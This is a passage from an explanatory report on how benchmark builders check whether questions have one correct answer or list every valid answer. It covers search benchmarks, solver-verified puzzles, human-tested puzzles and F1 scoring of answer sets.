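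Professional annotators then reviewed the remaining questions and confirmed that 70.8% of the final 544 had a unique answer. For the other 29.2%, they found no second answer after a thorough search but couldn't rule one out. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 34.7%. If every doubtful question had a second answer and GPT-5.5 had given it each time, its true score would be 63.9%. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on the searches having found any second answers that exist.

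*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It adapts questions from four existing benchmarks to a fixed collection of 553 million documents, so that later changes to the web cannot alter the answers. One agent audits each question and looks for plausible rival answers, a second searches for more, and a third checks the evidence for each decision. One of the researchers then reviews the result. A question with a single answer is accepted only if there is evidence that every plausible rival fails at least one constraint.

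The two standards differ when evidence is missing. Suppose a reviewer finds the Dublin film but can't find out where it was shot. LoHoSearch's automatic filter drops a question only if a rival answer satisfies all the conditions, so the question could survive. CMASS would reject it. The stricter standard takes more work and probably excludes some sound questions. Of the 423 questions that passed, only 243 kept their original form, and 92 needed a narrower scope. The audits also found inaccurate clues in questions from a version of BrowseComp.

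*Bathys* (2026), a project that generates questions for training search agents, also does not pass a question if a candidate answer remains unresolved. Its checking agent looks for competing answers before it sees the listed one, which should make it less likely to stop searching once it has confirmed the listed answer.

### Screening multiple-choice questions

Checking that a question has only one right answer is much easier when the question comes with a list of options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called answer pooling, which merges the options from several multiple-choice questions about the same passage into one list. The model must then match each question to its answer. Five questions with four options each give a list of 20. This makes guessing harder, but it also requires a uniqueness check, because an option written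 as a wrong answer to one question may be a right answer to another.

To find questions with more than one correct answer, Eltahir and colleagues showed three models the passage, a question, the merged list of options and the listed answer, and asked for any other option that also fit. They flagged a question if at least two models named another option. This flagged 113 of 1,500 questions (7.5%) on QuALITY, a benchmark about long texts. Gemini 3.6 Flash matched all five questions in a group correctly 52.0% of the time overall, and 56.2% of the time in groups with no flagged question.

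With only 20 options, each screening model is shown every possible rival answer, whereas on the open web some can stay hidden. The models can still misjudge these answers. All three came from Google, so they may make the same mistakes. One of them was Gemini 3.6 Flash, and removing questions on which it disagreed with the key would tend to raise its own score, whether or not the key was wrong.

People also find it hard to decide whether a second option is good enough to count. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes PubHealthBench, a set of 8,090 questions about UK government public health guidance. A language model wrote each question from a section of guidance, with one correct option and six wrong ones, and another model filtered out questions that seemed faulty.

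To test the filter, two experts independently classified 150 questions as valid or as having one of several faults, including more than one correct answer. They agreed on 81%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.39, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

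so chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement. The experts did 12 points better than that, out of a possible 31. These questions came from an early version of the generator that made many more errors, which Harris and colleagues chose so that the test would contain enough faulty examples. The low kappa therefore says little about how many questions in the final set are faulty. It does show that two qualified people can read the same question and options and disagree about whether it has one right answer.

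Harris and colleagues later reviewed 800 questions from the final set and estimated that 5.5% were invalid, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1% to 7.3%. In most of the invalid questions, an option marked wrong was as good as the keyed answer. A model that applied all the guidance correctly would still have to guess between the two and would get about half of these questions right, so the highest realistic score is about 97% (94.5% + 2.75%). GPT-4.5 scored 92.9% on the reviewed questions and 94.2% on the valid ones alone.

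### What a failed search can show

Except in checks with a closed list of options, failing to find a second answer doesn't prove that there isn't one. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues acknowledge this. To be certain, they would have to check all 553 million documents, which they consider infeasible.

The problem is worst for hard questions, because a search that often misses the listed answer will probably often miss an unlisted one too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mid-ranking model on LoHoSearch, found the listed answer at least once in 16 attempts on only 38.3% of questions. If second answers are equally hard to find, and 28 of every 100 draft questions have one, as in BrowseComp-ZH, a search of this strength would catch about 11 of the 28. After those 11 questions were removed, 17 of the remaining 89, or 19%, would still have a second answer. A check by models that mostly fail the benchmark is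 therefore weak evidence that its questions have only one answer. LoHoSearch itself should do better than this example, since its questions start with only one answer in the graph, and both stronger agents and people searched for others.

Defenders can reasonably reply that the alternatives face the same difficulty. A list of every valid answer also requires showing that none is missing, and a list of one is usually the easiest to check. In CMASS, an unresolved candidate counts against either kind of key, because it might be a rival to the single answer or a missing member of the set. Builders can also choose settings where a complete search is possible, such as a closed list of options or a generated puzzle whose solution a solver can prove unique.

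Supporters of single-answer questions can also argue that a benchmark doesn't need to be perfect. An error rate of 3% hardly affected the conclusions from SimpleQA in 2024, when the best model Wei and colleagues tested answered 42.7% of questions correctly. The same rate matters much more once scores pass 90%, because faulty questions then account for a large share of the remaining errors. Replacing those questions helps, but it weakens the comparison over time that made a fixed key attractive. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 4.0 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. These differences come partly from the new selection of questions, so researchers should compare models on the same version.

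### Whether these questions represent what people ask

A benchmark with a flawless answer key can still measure too little. Wei and colleagues call the restriction to short questions with one answer SimpleQA's main limitation, and leave open whether models that do well on them also write accurate long responses. Rewriting questions to have one answer also removes part of the task. When people ask where the Obamas met, a helpful model has to decide whether they want the city or the workplace, but SimpleQA's wording specifies which.

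Finding several answers also seems to be a partly separate skill from finding one. Some CMASS questions ask for a complete set, and a model gets credit only if it gives every member and no wrong answers. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also accepted incomplete sets with no wrong answers, accuracy rose by 15.5 points for Gemma 4 31B and 14.1 points for Qwen 3.5 9B, both smaller models, but by only 2.8 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. A benchmark of single-answer questions would not measure the difference between finding some answers and finding all of them.

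When Harris and colleagues removed the options from PubHealthBench and let models answer freely, every model did worse. OpenAI's o1 fell from 91% to 74%, and GPT-4.5 from 92% to 59%. Since the questions stayed the same, this is stronger evidence against multiple choice than against single-answer questions in general. Still, people who ask a chatbot for health advice don't supply seven options, so the multiple-choice scores would have been a poor guide to how well it would answer them.

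One response is to choose subjects that people care about. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) draws questions from topics that interest many users and keeps those whose answers are fixed or tied to a stated time, such as "Who was the US president in 1995?" *AA-Omniscience* draws its topics from fields that account for 44% of US wages. Both choices make the subject matter more realistic, but neither restores the questions that the builders removed for having several answers.

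OpenAI defends BrowseComp more modestly, comparing it to programming competitions, which are an incomplete but useful test of coding agents, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*. Competition results are useful partly because judges can determine whether a solution is correct. Other benchmark builders evidently find the tradeoff worthwhile, since *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark about Korea, still bars any question with more than one plausible answer. The comparison to programming competitions supports using such scores as evidence of how well a model gives short factual answers or searches persistently. It gives much less support to using them as a general measure of a model's knowledge or reliability, because the questions people ask often have several good answers.

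## Proving that a generated puzzle has one solution

For many logic puzzles, a program can prove that there is only one solution. The rules are formal and the possible solutions are finite, so the program can rule out every alternative. Benchmark builders can generate such puzzles in large numbers and prove that a one-entry answer key is complete for each one. A web search that finds no second answer can't prove that a question has only one, because some documents always remain unread.

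### Forbidding the known solution

The proof comes from a solver, a program that takes a set of rules and either returns a solution that satisfies all of them or reports that none exists. The standard procedure has five steps:

1. The generator picks a complete solution at random and hides it.
2. It derives clues that are true of the hidden solution.
3. The solver looks for any solution that fits the clues.
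4. The generator forbids that solution and runs the solver again.
5. If the solver now finds nothing, the puzzle has exactly one solution. Otherwise the generator adds a clue and repeats the check, or discards the puzzle.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cy each have a different drink, and the drinks are tea, coffee and milk. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible assignments. In the hidden solution, Ada has coffee, Ben has milk and Cy has tea.

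| Clue added | Assignments left (Ada, Ben, Cy) | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | tea-coffee-milk, tea-milk-coffee, coffee-tea-milk, coffee-milk-tea, milk-tea-coffee, milk-coffee-tea | 6 |
| Ada does not have tea | coffee-tea-milk, coffee-milk-tea, milk-tea-coffee, milk-coffee-tea | 4 |
| Ben does not have coffee | coffee-tea-milk, coffee-milk-tea, milk-tea-coffee | 3 |
| Cy does not have milk | coffee-milk-tea, milk-tea-coffee | 2 |
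| Ada has coffee | coffee-milk-tea | 1 |

The first three clues still allow two solutions. If the generator stopped there and stored only the hidden solution, the grader would reject a model that gave Ada milk, Ben tea and Cy coffee, although that answer satisfies every clue. To prevent this, the generator runs the solver a second time with the hidden solution forbidden. The solver returns the other assignment, so the generator adds the clue "Ada has coffee". The next run finds no other solution, so the key is complete. The new clue also makes two of the earlier ones redundant, since "Ada has coffee" and "Cy does not have milk" are enough to determine the solution.

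Adding one more rule forbids the known solution. For Sudoku, *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (Williams, 2026) counts the cells in which a candidate grid matches the known solution and requires the count to be at most 80 out of 81. Only the known solution matches in all 81 cells, so the rule excludes only that grid. If the solver proves that no grid satisfies all the rules, including the new one, the known solution is unique. For the drinks, the equivalent rule is that at most two of the three people have the drink they have in the known solution.

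Proving that a puzzle has only one solution is a different task from finding a solution, because it means ruling out every other grid. In computer science, deciding whether a second solution exists is called the Another Solution Problem, and no known method solves it quickly for Sudoku as the grid grows. Ordinary 9 × 9 puzzles are manageable, but Williams found that the effort varies widely, even between two 17-clue puzzles that could be completed with the simplest deductions. One solver set-up proved the first unique while simplifying the problem, before its main calculation began, but needed 16,367 steps of that calculation for the second. With the simplification switched off, the two proofs took 16,681 and 26,353 steps. A solver that runs out of time has not proved uniqueness, even if it has found no second solution.

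### BeyondBench: unique solutions and complete lists

*BEYONDBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2025) generates new problems for 44 kinds of task, so that models can't have memorized the answers. Its logic grid puzzles are larger versions of the drinks puzzle. The generator starts from a random valid assignment and adds clues until only one solution remains. It uses five types of clue, from plain statements such as "Ada has coffee" to chains that compare three people, and includes more of the complex types at higher difficulty levels.

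A Sudoku generator fills a whole grid and then deletes digits one at a time, restoring any digit whose removal allows a second solution. It stops counting solutions at two, because a second one is enough to restore the digit. Srivastava and colleagues report that models scored 80% to 90% on 4 × 4 grids and below 10% on 9 × 9 grids. If every puzzle was proven to have only one solution, correct answers missing from the key cannot explain the drop.

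Some puzzles naturally have several solutions. In the N-Queens puzzle, the solver must place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another. A 4 × 4 board has two solutions, and a standard 8 × 8 board has 92. BeyondBench computes all the solutions and accepts any of them. This is practical because there are few solutions and a program can find them all.

For arithmetic puzzles in which each letter stands for a different digit, Srivastava and colleagues also describe a rule of thumb. They define a puzzle's constraint density as

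density = (k(k − 1)/2 + m + d) / k

where k is the number of different letters, m is the number of letters that start a word and therefore can't be zero, and d is roughly the number of digits in the largest number. In their experience, unique solutions emerge above a density of about 1.5 for addition and 2.0 for multiplication.

The thresholds can't replace a search for a second solution. The puzzle AB + CD = EF has six letters, three of which start a word, and its largest number has two digits, so its density is (15 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 3.3, more than twice the threshold for addition. But it has at least two solutions, 12 + 35 = 47 and 35 + 12 = 47. Because the first term of the density alone contributes (k − 1)/2, every addition puzzle with at least four letters exceeds 1.5, and every multiplication puzzle with at least five letters exceeds 2.0. BeyondBench does not depend on the thresholds,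 since its generator also searches exhaustively for a second solution and changes the words or retries if it finds one. A six-letter puzzle has only 151,200 possible digit assignments to check.

Srivastava and colleagues describe another task, Boolean satisfiability, inconsistently. In this task, the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. They write in one place that every problem has exactly one solution, and in another that most of their formulas have several. The second statement fits their generator, which guarantees that a hidden assignment works but has no step to exclude others. Their equation for random problems gives an average of 2¹⁰ × (7/8)³⁰, or about 19, satisfying assignments for a problem with 10 variables and 30 three-part clauses. A key with only the hidden assignment would reject most valid answers. Their grading procedure avoids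 this by testing the model's assignment against the formula.

### What the proof covers

A solver proves that the formal version of a puzzle has one solution, but models usually read a version in English. If the drinks puzzle said only that Ada, Ben and Cy "each have tea, coffee or milk", a reader could reasonably think two people might have the same drink. The four clues would then allow four solutions, because Ben could have tea or milk and Cy could have tea or coffee. The solver would still find one solution, since its formal rules require three different drinks. The same problem can occur in LoHoSearch when a model turns links in a graph into sentences.

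In *PuzzleClone*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a check on this translation. They encoded 86 existing puzzles by hand as templates with adjustable names, numbers and conditions. A program filled each template at random, and either the general-purpose solver Z3 or a custom program computed the answer. They generated 1,000 variants of each puzzle and had 83,657 in total after removing duplicates. To test a template, they put the original puzzle's values back into it and compared the computed answer with the known one. If the two differed, the encoding had an error. Passing this test does not show that a new variant has only one valid answer, which requires a separate test of that variant.

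Random conditions can also contradict one another. Xiong and colleagues report that hard puzzles are relatively rare in their set because adding variables and constraints makes a puzzle more likely to be unsolvable. A generator that starts from a hidden solution avoids contradictions because every clue is true of that solution.

Some puzzles have several solutions but still lead to a question with one valid answer. Xiong and colleagues illustrate their method with a puzzle in which three students buy food, and the question is which of four statements must be true. The conditions imply that Bob bought chips and pies and that Chris bought hamburgers and hotdogs. Alice could have bought hamburgers and hotdogs, or hamburgers and chips. Option A, "Alice bought hamburgers", is true in both cases and is the only correct answer.

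For questions like this, the uniqueness check has to test each option by having the solver look for a solution in which that option is false. If the solver finds none, the option must be true. The question is sound if exactly one option must be true. This test would have caught an error in the printed example, which gives D as the answer. Option D states that Alice and Bob bought exactly one product in common, which is true only if Alice bought chips.

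The new puzzle printed alongside it has no solution. One student, Mason, must have bought three of five foods. The conditions rule out tacos and brownies for him, and because he bought pasta they also rule out sushi, which leaves only pasta and curry. Running a solver to find even one solution would have exposed the contradiction. Both faults may be slips in preparing the illustration, so they reveal little about the other puzzles in the set, but they show why a generator should run the check on the final puzzle, once all changes to its conditions have been made.

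Games need a different kind of filter, because a position usually allows many legal moves and the question is which one is best. For Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), a program plays random games to the middle and keeps only positions with a single best next move. The benchmark has 100 such positions, and a grader compares the model's move with the key. Epoch AI keeps the game secret to keep developers from preparing for it, and has not published any positions, so outsiders can't check the filter. A complete search from a position would prove that one move is best, while a program that looks only some moves ahead would give an estimate.

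### Puzzles that no solver can settle

A solver can only rule out alternatives within a defined set of possibilities, and many familiar puzzles don't define one. The sequence "1, 2, 4, ?" continues with 8 if each term is double the previous one, or with 7 if the differences are 1, 2 and 3. Neither rule is more correct than the other, and a solver can't count the rules that fit because there are infinitely many.

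Adding terms doesn't fully solve the problem. The formula

(n² − n + 2)/2 + (x − 7)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/6

gives 1, 2 and 4 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and then gives x, whatever number x is. With x = 8, the sequence runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 15. So even "1, 2, 4, 8, ?" has a second defensible answer besides 16, although most people would prefer doubling because it is simpler.

A generator can make such a question precise by restricting the rules. If the question states that each term is a fixed multiple of the one before, only 8 is valid. A program can also keep a list of permitted rules, find those that fit the given terms and reject the sequence if those rules predict different next terms. The answer is then unique only relative to the list, so readers need to know what is on it. BeyondBench's prompts for sequence tasks give the model some guidance by naming possible kinds of rule, but one prompt includes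 polynomials, interleaved sequences and rules that change at certain positions, a range wide enough to justify almost any next number.

Tests in the style of ARC, a benchmark in which solvers infer a rule from a few examples of colored grids, allow two attempts. The second attempt can compensate for some underdetermined puzzles, because a solver who sees two plausible rules can submit the result of each, such as 7 and 8 for "1, 2, 4, ?" If three or more rules fit, both attempts may still miss the listed answer. A second attempt also raises scores on puzzles with one answer. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts would score 1 − 0.7² = 51% if its two attempts were independent, so scores from one and two attempts are not comparable.

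Word-grouping puzzles depend on associations between words. One example is the *New York Times* game Connections, which researchers were already using to test language models in 2024. Players sort 16 words into four groups of four. A smaller puzzle might use the words Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Ford, Honda, Fiat and Mercury. The writer intends four planets and four makes of car, with Mercury as a trap because it is both. But Saturn was also a make of car, so Mercury and Saturn can swap places. A program that tried every grouping would find this second solution only if its list of car makes included Saturn. No list of associations is complete, since words can also share a spelling pattern, a rhyme or a place in a song title.

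Riddles have the same weakness. The answer to "What has keys but opens no locks?" could be a piano or a computer keyboard. A writer can exclude the keyboard by asking what has 88 keys, but has to think of the keyboard first. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) used models to find such answers in *PHANTOM RECALL*. They altered 25 well-known puzzles into 149 variants with different solutions, to see whether models would work out the new answer or repeat the familiar one. Whenever a model gave an unintended but logically valid answer, they reworded the puzzle to exclude it.

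This check misses any valid answer that no tested model gives, and a later model with different associations may give one. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to limit the possible answers, for example by offering three candidates. A choice of three is easier to grade, but a model that guesses has a one-in-three chance of being right.

### Testing puzzles on people

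In linguistics olympiads, high-school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2025) cites three tests by Alfred Zhurinsky, a founder of these competitions, for rejecting bad puzzles. One test excludes puzzles with "parasitic solutions", which fit the examples but are wrong in the actual language.

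Suppose that in an invented language *mata* means "dog", *matati* means "dogs" and *kolo* means "house", and students must translate "houses". They could form the plural by adding *-ti*, which gives *koloti*, or by repeating the word's last consonant and adding *-i*, which gives *kololi*. Both rules fit the one example, so a student who answers *kololi* has reasoned correctly even if the key lists only *koloti*. A second pair, *suna* and *sunati*, would rule out the repeated consonant.

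An answer can also be true without following from the examples. In one olympiad puzzle, solvers match Georgian place names to their English equivalents by working out the alphabet. The expected answer for one name is "Sakartvelo", the Georgian name for the country. OpenAI's model o1 answered "Georgia", which is a correct translation. Whether that answer is valid depends on whether the instructions require a transliteration, so the puzzle's writer could remove the doubt by making them clearer.

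Majmudar and Filatova had the OpenAI models o1 and GPT-4o generate 18 puzzles about Greek, Gujarati and Spanish. The prompts included Zhurinsky's tests, but only six puzzles were valid. Seven required outside knowledge, four only asked solvers to repeat the examples, and one contained an error. Both models are now old, and current ones may do better, but telling these two to avoid faulty puzzles clearly did not remove the need to check them.

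Three experienced competitors then tried three of the generated puzzles and two from past olympiads, with up to 15 minutes for each. All three solved both olympiad puzzles and the generated Spanish one. They averaged 6.6% on the Greek puzzle because its examples did not contain enough information. The Gujarati result is harder to interpret because one solver got every answer right, another got every answer wrong, and the third made no attempt because the number of people in the dialogue was confusing. With so few solvers, disagreement can come from a second valid solution, an unclear puzzle or a mistake, and someone has to read the solvers' reasoning to find out which.

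*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on a much larger group of solvers. Its 23,777 puzzles come from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post riddles, ciphers and logic problems for others to solve. The person who posts a puzzle usually knows the answer and marks one reply as accepted. Sharma and colleagues kept puzzles that had an accepted answer and that moderators had not closed, and built the key from those answers.

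An answer's acceptance on the website is strong evidence that it is valid. One of the researchers, who knows the site well, estimates that about 99% of accepted answers are correct. Acceptance is weaker evidence that no other answer is valid, because the site allows only one accepted reply per puzzle. The same researcher estimates that about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer. Posters often confirm the additional answers in the comments, but the benchmark does not yet give credit for them.

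Five percent of the main evaluation set of 255 puzzles is about 13 puzzles. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model tested, scored 74.8%. If the grader had rejected a valid answer from it on all of those puzzles, its true accuracy would be about 80%. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the model will have given the listed answer or a wrong one on some of them. The comments could be used to measure the effect, since they record valid answers that many independent solvers have proposed.

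Some posters also add hints, which can serve the same purpose as an extra clue. When Sharma and colleagues removed the hints, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on 38 puzzles fell from 55.3% to 44.7%. Hints make the intended answer easier to find and can rule out rival answers, but the scores don't measure these effects separately.

### What discarding underdetermined puzzles costs

If a benchmark's key allows only one answer per puzzle, discarding a puzzle with two solutions is usually better than keeping it. But a benchmark that contains only uniquely solvable puzzles doesn't test whether a model can recognize that information is missing. After the first three clues in the drinks puzzle, the correct conclusion is that Ada has either coffee or milk. A model that confidently chooses coffee at that point has reasoned incorrectly, even if its answer matches the hidden solution, and the benchmark can't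 detect this mistake if the generator always adds a fourth clue.

The guarantee of a unique solution also makes the task easier, because a model that has found one solution doesn't have to check whether the clues allow another. In practice, people often have to make that check themselves, for example when deciding whether the evidence identifies one cause of a fault or leaves two possible. Williams's measurements suggest that a benchmark of completed grids would test this ability poorly, because a Sudoku that takes more effort to solve doesn't always take more effort to prove unique.

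Repairing a puzzle can change its difficulty too. Adding the clue "Ada has coffee" removes the second solution but gives away one person's drink. Offering three possible answers to a riddle removes most of the search for an idea. If builders discard the puzzles they can't repair, the benchmark will contain fewer that depend on wordplay or loose associations and more that a solver program can process. Its average score will then mainly reflect skill at formal puzzles.

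Builders don't need to discard a puzzle with several solutions if a program can find them all. They can accept any valid solution, as BeyondBench does for N-Queens, or use a checker. They can also ask for every solution and measure exactly what share a model finds.

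## The case for listing every correct answer and scoring the set

Supporters of complete answer lists would keep questions with several valid answers and put them all in the key. They argue that people ask such questions all the time, and that a good response covers every answer the person might need. For example, the most useful reply to the question about the snake in *The Jungle Book* names the voice actors from both films. If the key lists only one actor, that reply can score no higher than a reply that gives only that actor's name, and under SimpleQA's rules it might score nothing.

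Scoring the whole set, rather than accepting any one correct answer, can also change which model looks better. On ElephantBench, which Pan and colleagues built from disagreements between sources, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave at least one listed answer and no incorrect ones on 96.1% of the questions, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 94.6%. But Claude Opus 4.8 gave every listed answer on 44.2% of the questions, compared with 32.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

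### AmbigQA and its repair

This approach to ambiguous questions goes back to *AmbigQA* (2020), which took its questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Annotators rewrote each ambiguous question as several more precise ones and gave each rewrite its own answer. The 2,002 AmbigQA questions that Zhang and colleagues use as a test set have 2.1 answers on average.

Tang and colleagues needed reliable answer lists for their study of which readings of a question a model knows, and they found several kinds of fault in AmbigQA's. Some questions were unambiguous and had several answers only because the rewrites changed their meaning. "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" has one answer, but a rewrite narrowed it to the first woman to do so. "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" is a single two-part request that the rewrites split. "What is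 the latest version of iPhone software?" had rewrites for three different release dates. The answer depends on the date, but someone asking today doesn't want a list of old versions. By contrast, "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?" is ambiguous, because botanists and cooks classify it differently.

Other questions were ambiguous, but their lists omitted valid readings or included false or irrelevant answers. Tang and colleagues selected 96 ambiguous questions, repaired their lists where necessary and wrote four new questions to make AmbigQA-HQ, a set of 100. They required each rewrite to have exactly one answer, which also had to be valid for the original question. They merged rewrites with the same answer and added missing plausible readings.

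| Question | Fault in AmbigQA | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the girl in ZZ Top's "Legs" video? | One rewrite covered three women | A separate rewrite for each woman |
| When did *The Haves and the Have Nots* start? | The list included dates for three episodes from 2017 | Only the stage play (2011) and the TV series (2013) remain |
| Who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart"? | Six rewrites led to two answers | One rewrite for the writer and producer, one for the original singer |
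| When was the first *Texas Chainsaw Massacre* movie made? | The filming date was wrong | July–August 1973 replaces July 1974 |

AmbigQA-HQ shows that a list written by people can include entries that don't belong and leave out correct answers. It is a hand-picked selection, so it gives no error rate for AmbigQA as a whole.

### Answer-level F1

A list of answers needs a scoring rule that gives partial credit. A common choice is answer-level F1, which combines precision against the key with key recall. If a response contains some number of listed answers, called hits, then

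F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × hits / (answers given + answers in the key)

A response scores 100% only if it gives every listed answer and nothing else. Leaving out a listed answer lowers recall, and adding an unlisted one lowers precision.

F1 also penalizes a valid answer that the list omits. For the question about the owner of Rodney Crowell's record label, the original key lists Warner but not Sony. The scores change as follows once Sony is added:

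| Response | Key lists Warner | Key lists Warner and Sony |
|---|---|---|
| Warner | 100% | 67% |
| Sony | 0% | 67% |
| Warner and Sony | 67% | 100% |

When a question has two correct answers but the key lists only one, a model that gives both loses a third of its F1 credit. Adding the second answer to the key restores that credit, and a model that leaves the answer out loses a third instead. F1 therefore rewards complete answers only to the extent that the key is complete.

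Under this formula, an extra answer raises the expected F1 only if the chance that it matches a new entry in the key is more than half the current F1. Suppose three of a response's four answers match entries in a four-entry key, so its F1 is 6/8 = 75%. A fifth answer then needs a better than 37.5% chance of being the missing entry. A model that is certain an answer is true, but puts the chance that the key lists it at 30%, would score higher on average by leaving it out.

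Wrong entries in the answer list also distort scores. AmbigQA's list for *The Haves and the Have Nots* had five dates, of which two were right. A model that gave exactly those two would have an F1 of 4/7, or 57%, against the original list and 100% after the three wrong dates were removed.

Tang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on two versions of AmbigQA, asking it once per question to list all plausible answers. They compared each list with the reference answers that the model could reliably give when the question was precise. Its average F1 was 68.5% on AmbigQA-HQ and 46.9% on 1,000 questions from the original. They think annotation errors in the original are the likely cause of the gap. The two sets contain mostly different questions, so some of the gap may come from how the questions were selected.

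### Collecting answers with search models

Hiring people to find every answer is slow, particularly for questions that require several searches. A²Search, the project by Zhang and colleagues, automates the work in four steps:

1. Sample: Five search models answer each question 16 times, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For 49,938 questions, this produced almost four million answers, each with a record of the searches behind it.
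2. Filter: A language model removes answers that mean the same as the one in the key. If none of a model's 16 answers matched the key, the pipeline discards all 16, on the assumption that the model could not solve the question. After removing duplicates, Zhang and colleagues had 208,829 candidates.
3. Verify: Four LLM judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and o4-mini) read each search record and decide whether it supports the answer. A candidate needs at least three votes of "supported", and 19,529 passed.
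4. Group: Claude 3.7 Sonnet merges answers that mean the same thing, such as "five" and "5".

The pipeline found alternative answers for 19.0% of the questions. The rate was highest, at 27.6%, in MuSiQue, whose questions chain several facts together. It was 19.3% in Natural Questions and 7.2% in 2Wiki, another set of multi-step questions.

To check the results, two of the researchers judged 100 of the answers that had passed, and agreed that 96% were valid alternatives. This is good evidence that the pipeline adds few wrong answers. It does not test whether the pipeline found all the right ones, and the same check suggests that it missed many. Zhang and colleagues repeated it for other voting thresholds, and multiplying each rate by the number of candidates gives a rough count of valid answers:

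| Votes required | Candidates kept | Judged valid by people | Implied valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,986 | 64% | 36,500 |
| 2 | 36,096 | 79% | 28,500 |
| 3 | 19,529 | 96% | 18,700 |
| 4 | 9,655 | 99% | 9,600 |

By this estimate, requiring three votes discarded about half of the valid candidates that had at least one vote. The counts are approximate because each rate comes from only 100 answers, and the counts include some synonyms that the last step would merge. A strict threshold makes sense for training data, where a wrong answer would teach the model something false, but in a benchmark's key each discarded valid answer could later cause a false rejection.

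The filter can also miss a valid alternative when a search model gives it every time and never gives the listed answer, because the pipeline then treats the model as unable to solve the question. For 13.2% of the questions, none of the 80 attempts matched the key, so the pipeline could not add any alternatives. Some of those questions probably have wrong keys, and those are where a correct alternative would be most useful.

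Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to seven test sets, with six attempts per model instead of 16. They found alternative answers for 19.7% of questions in MuSiQue, 14.7% in PopQA, 12.7% in Natural Questions, 11.1% in HotpotQA, 8.6% in 2Wiki, 8.0% in Bamboogle and 7.0% in TriviaQA. They call these figures coarse estimates. More attempts would probably have found more answers, so the true rates may be higher.

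Longer answer lists also appear to make better training data. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the expanded keys and another on the same questions with the original one-answer keys. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on the expanded keys averaged an F1 of 48.4% across four multi-step benchmarks, compared with 44.4% for the model trained on the original keys.

Both scores come from the benchmarks' original keys, so a valid second answer counted against the model that gave it, and the true gain may be larger. But a model can also raise its score by hedging between two candidates. If each has a 50% chance of being the listed answer, giving one has an expected F1 of 50%, while giving both guarantees 67%. The lead was similar on AmbigQA (48.1% to 44.6%), whose keys include alternative answers. That is better evidence that the model found valid second answers, although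 hedging can help there too.

The reward during training strongly affected how many answers the model gave. A response with at least one hit earned 1 − α(1 − F1), where α sets the penalty for an imperfect list. With α at 0.8, the model learned to give a single answer almost every time. With α at 0.2, any hit earned at least 80% of the full reward, and the model learned to list many candidates. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.4, and their model averaged 1.51 answers per question. The length of a model's list is therefore a poor guide to how many correct answers it could give.

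### Answers from a database

A program can compute the answer set if the facts are already in a database. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,600 questions generated this way from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. Half of the questions contain a name that several things share. One of these asks which films were directed by cast members of *City of God*. The program looks up the film's cast and then the films they directed. Since Wikidata has a 2002 film and a 2011 film with that title, the program runs the same steps for each. It finds two films for the first and four for the second, and the key stores them as separate groups. A language model then turns the steps into an ordinary question.

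The answer sets are large, with an average of 8.8 entries for questions without a shared name and 10.3 for the others. GPT-5 could search Wikipedia while answering, but still left out many entries:

| | Precision | Key recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared name | 93% | 71% | 21% |
| Shared name | 91% | 48% | 13% |

The high precision means that few of GPT-5's answers were missing from the key, so an incomplete key caused few false rejections. The low recall is harder to attribute to flaws in the key. GPT-5 would have scored much higher on a benchmark that required only one answer per question, because most of its answers were correct.

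Ji and colleagues write that running the steps on the database guarantees complete answers, but they also acknowledge that Wikidata can be out of date or lack entries, so the guarantee covers only what the database contains. One of their printed examples is a question about which actors have appeared in both a Martin Scorsese film and a Quentin Tarantino film, with seven names as the answer. The list omits Samuel L. Jackson, who was in *Goodfellas* and *Pulp Fiction*, and Rosanna Arquette, who was in *After Hours* and *Pulp Fiction*. If the printed list is the full key, a model that gave all seven names and these two would have an F1 of 14/16, or about 88%, and fail on exact match.

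Exact match is especially sensitive to errors in long keys. Three annotators checked 90 questions without a shared name and judged 91.6% of the key entries correct. If the errors fell at random, only 0.916⁹ = 45% of keys with nine entries would be error-free, and a correct response would fail to match the other 55%. The errors probably cluster in fewer questions than that, but some of GPT-5's failures on exact match may still be due to errors in the key. For questions with a shared name, the annotators checked only whether the key had identified the right things with that name, so their similar figure of 91.2% is only weak evidence of how accurate the final answers are.

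### Answers on which sources disagree

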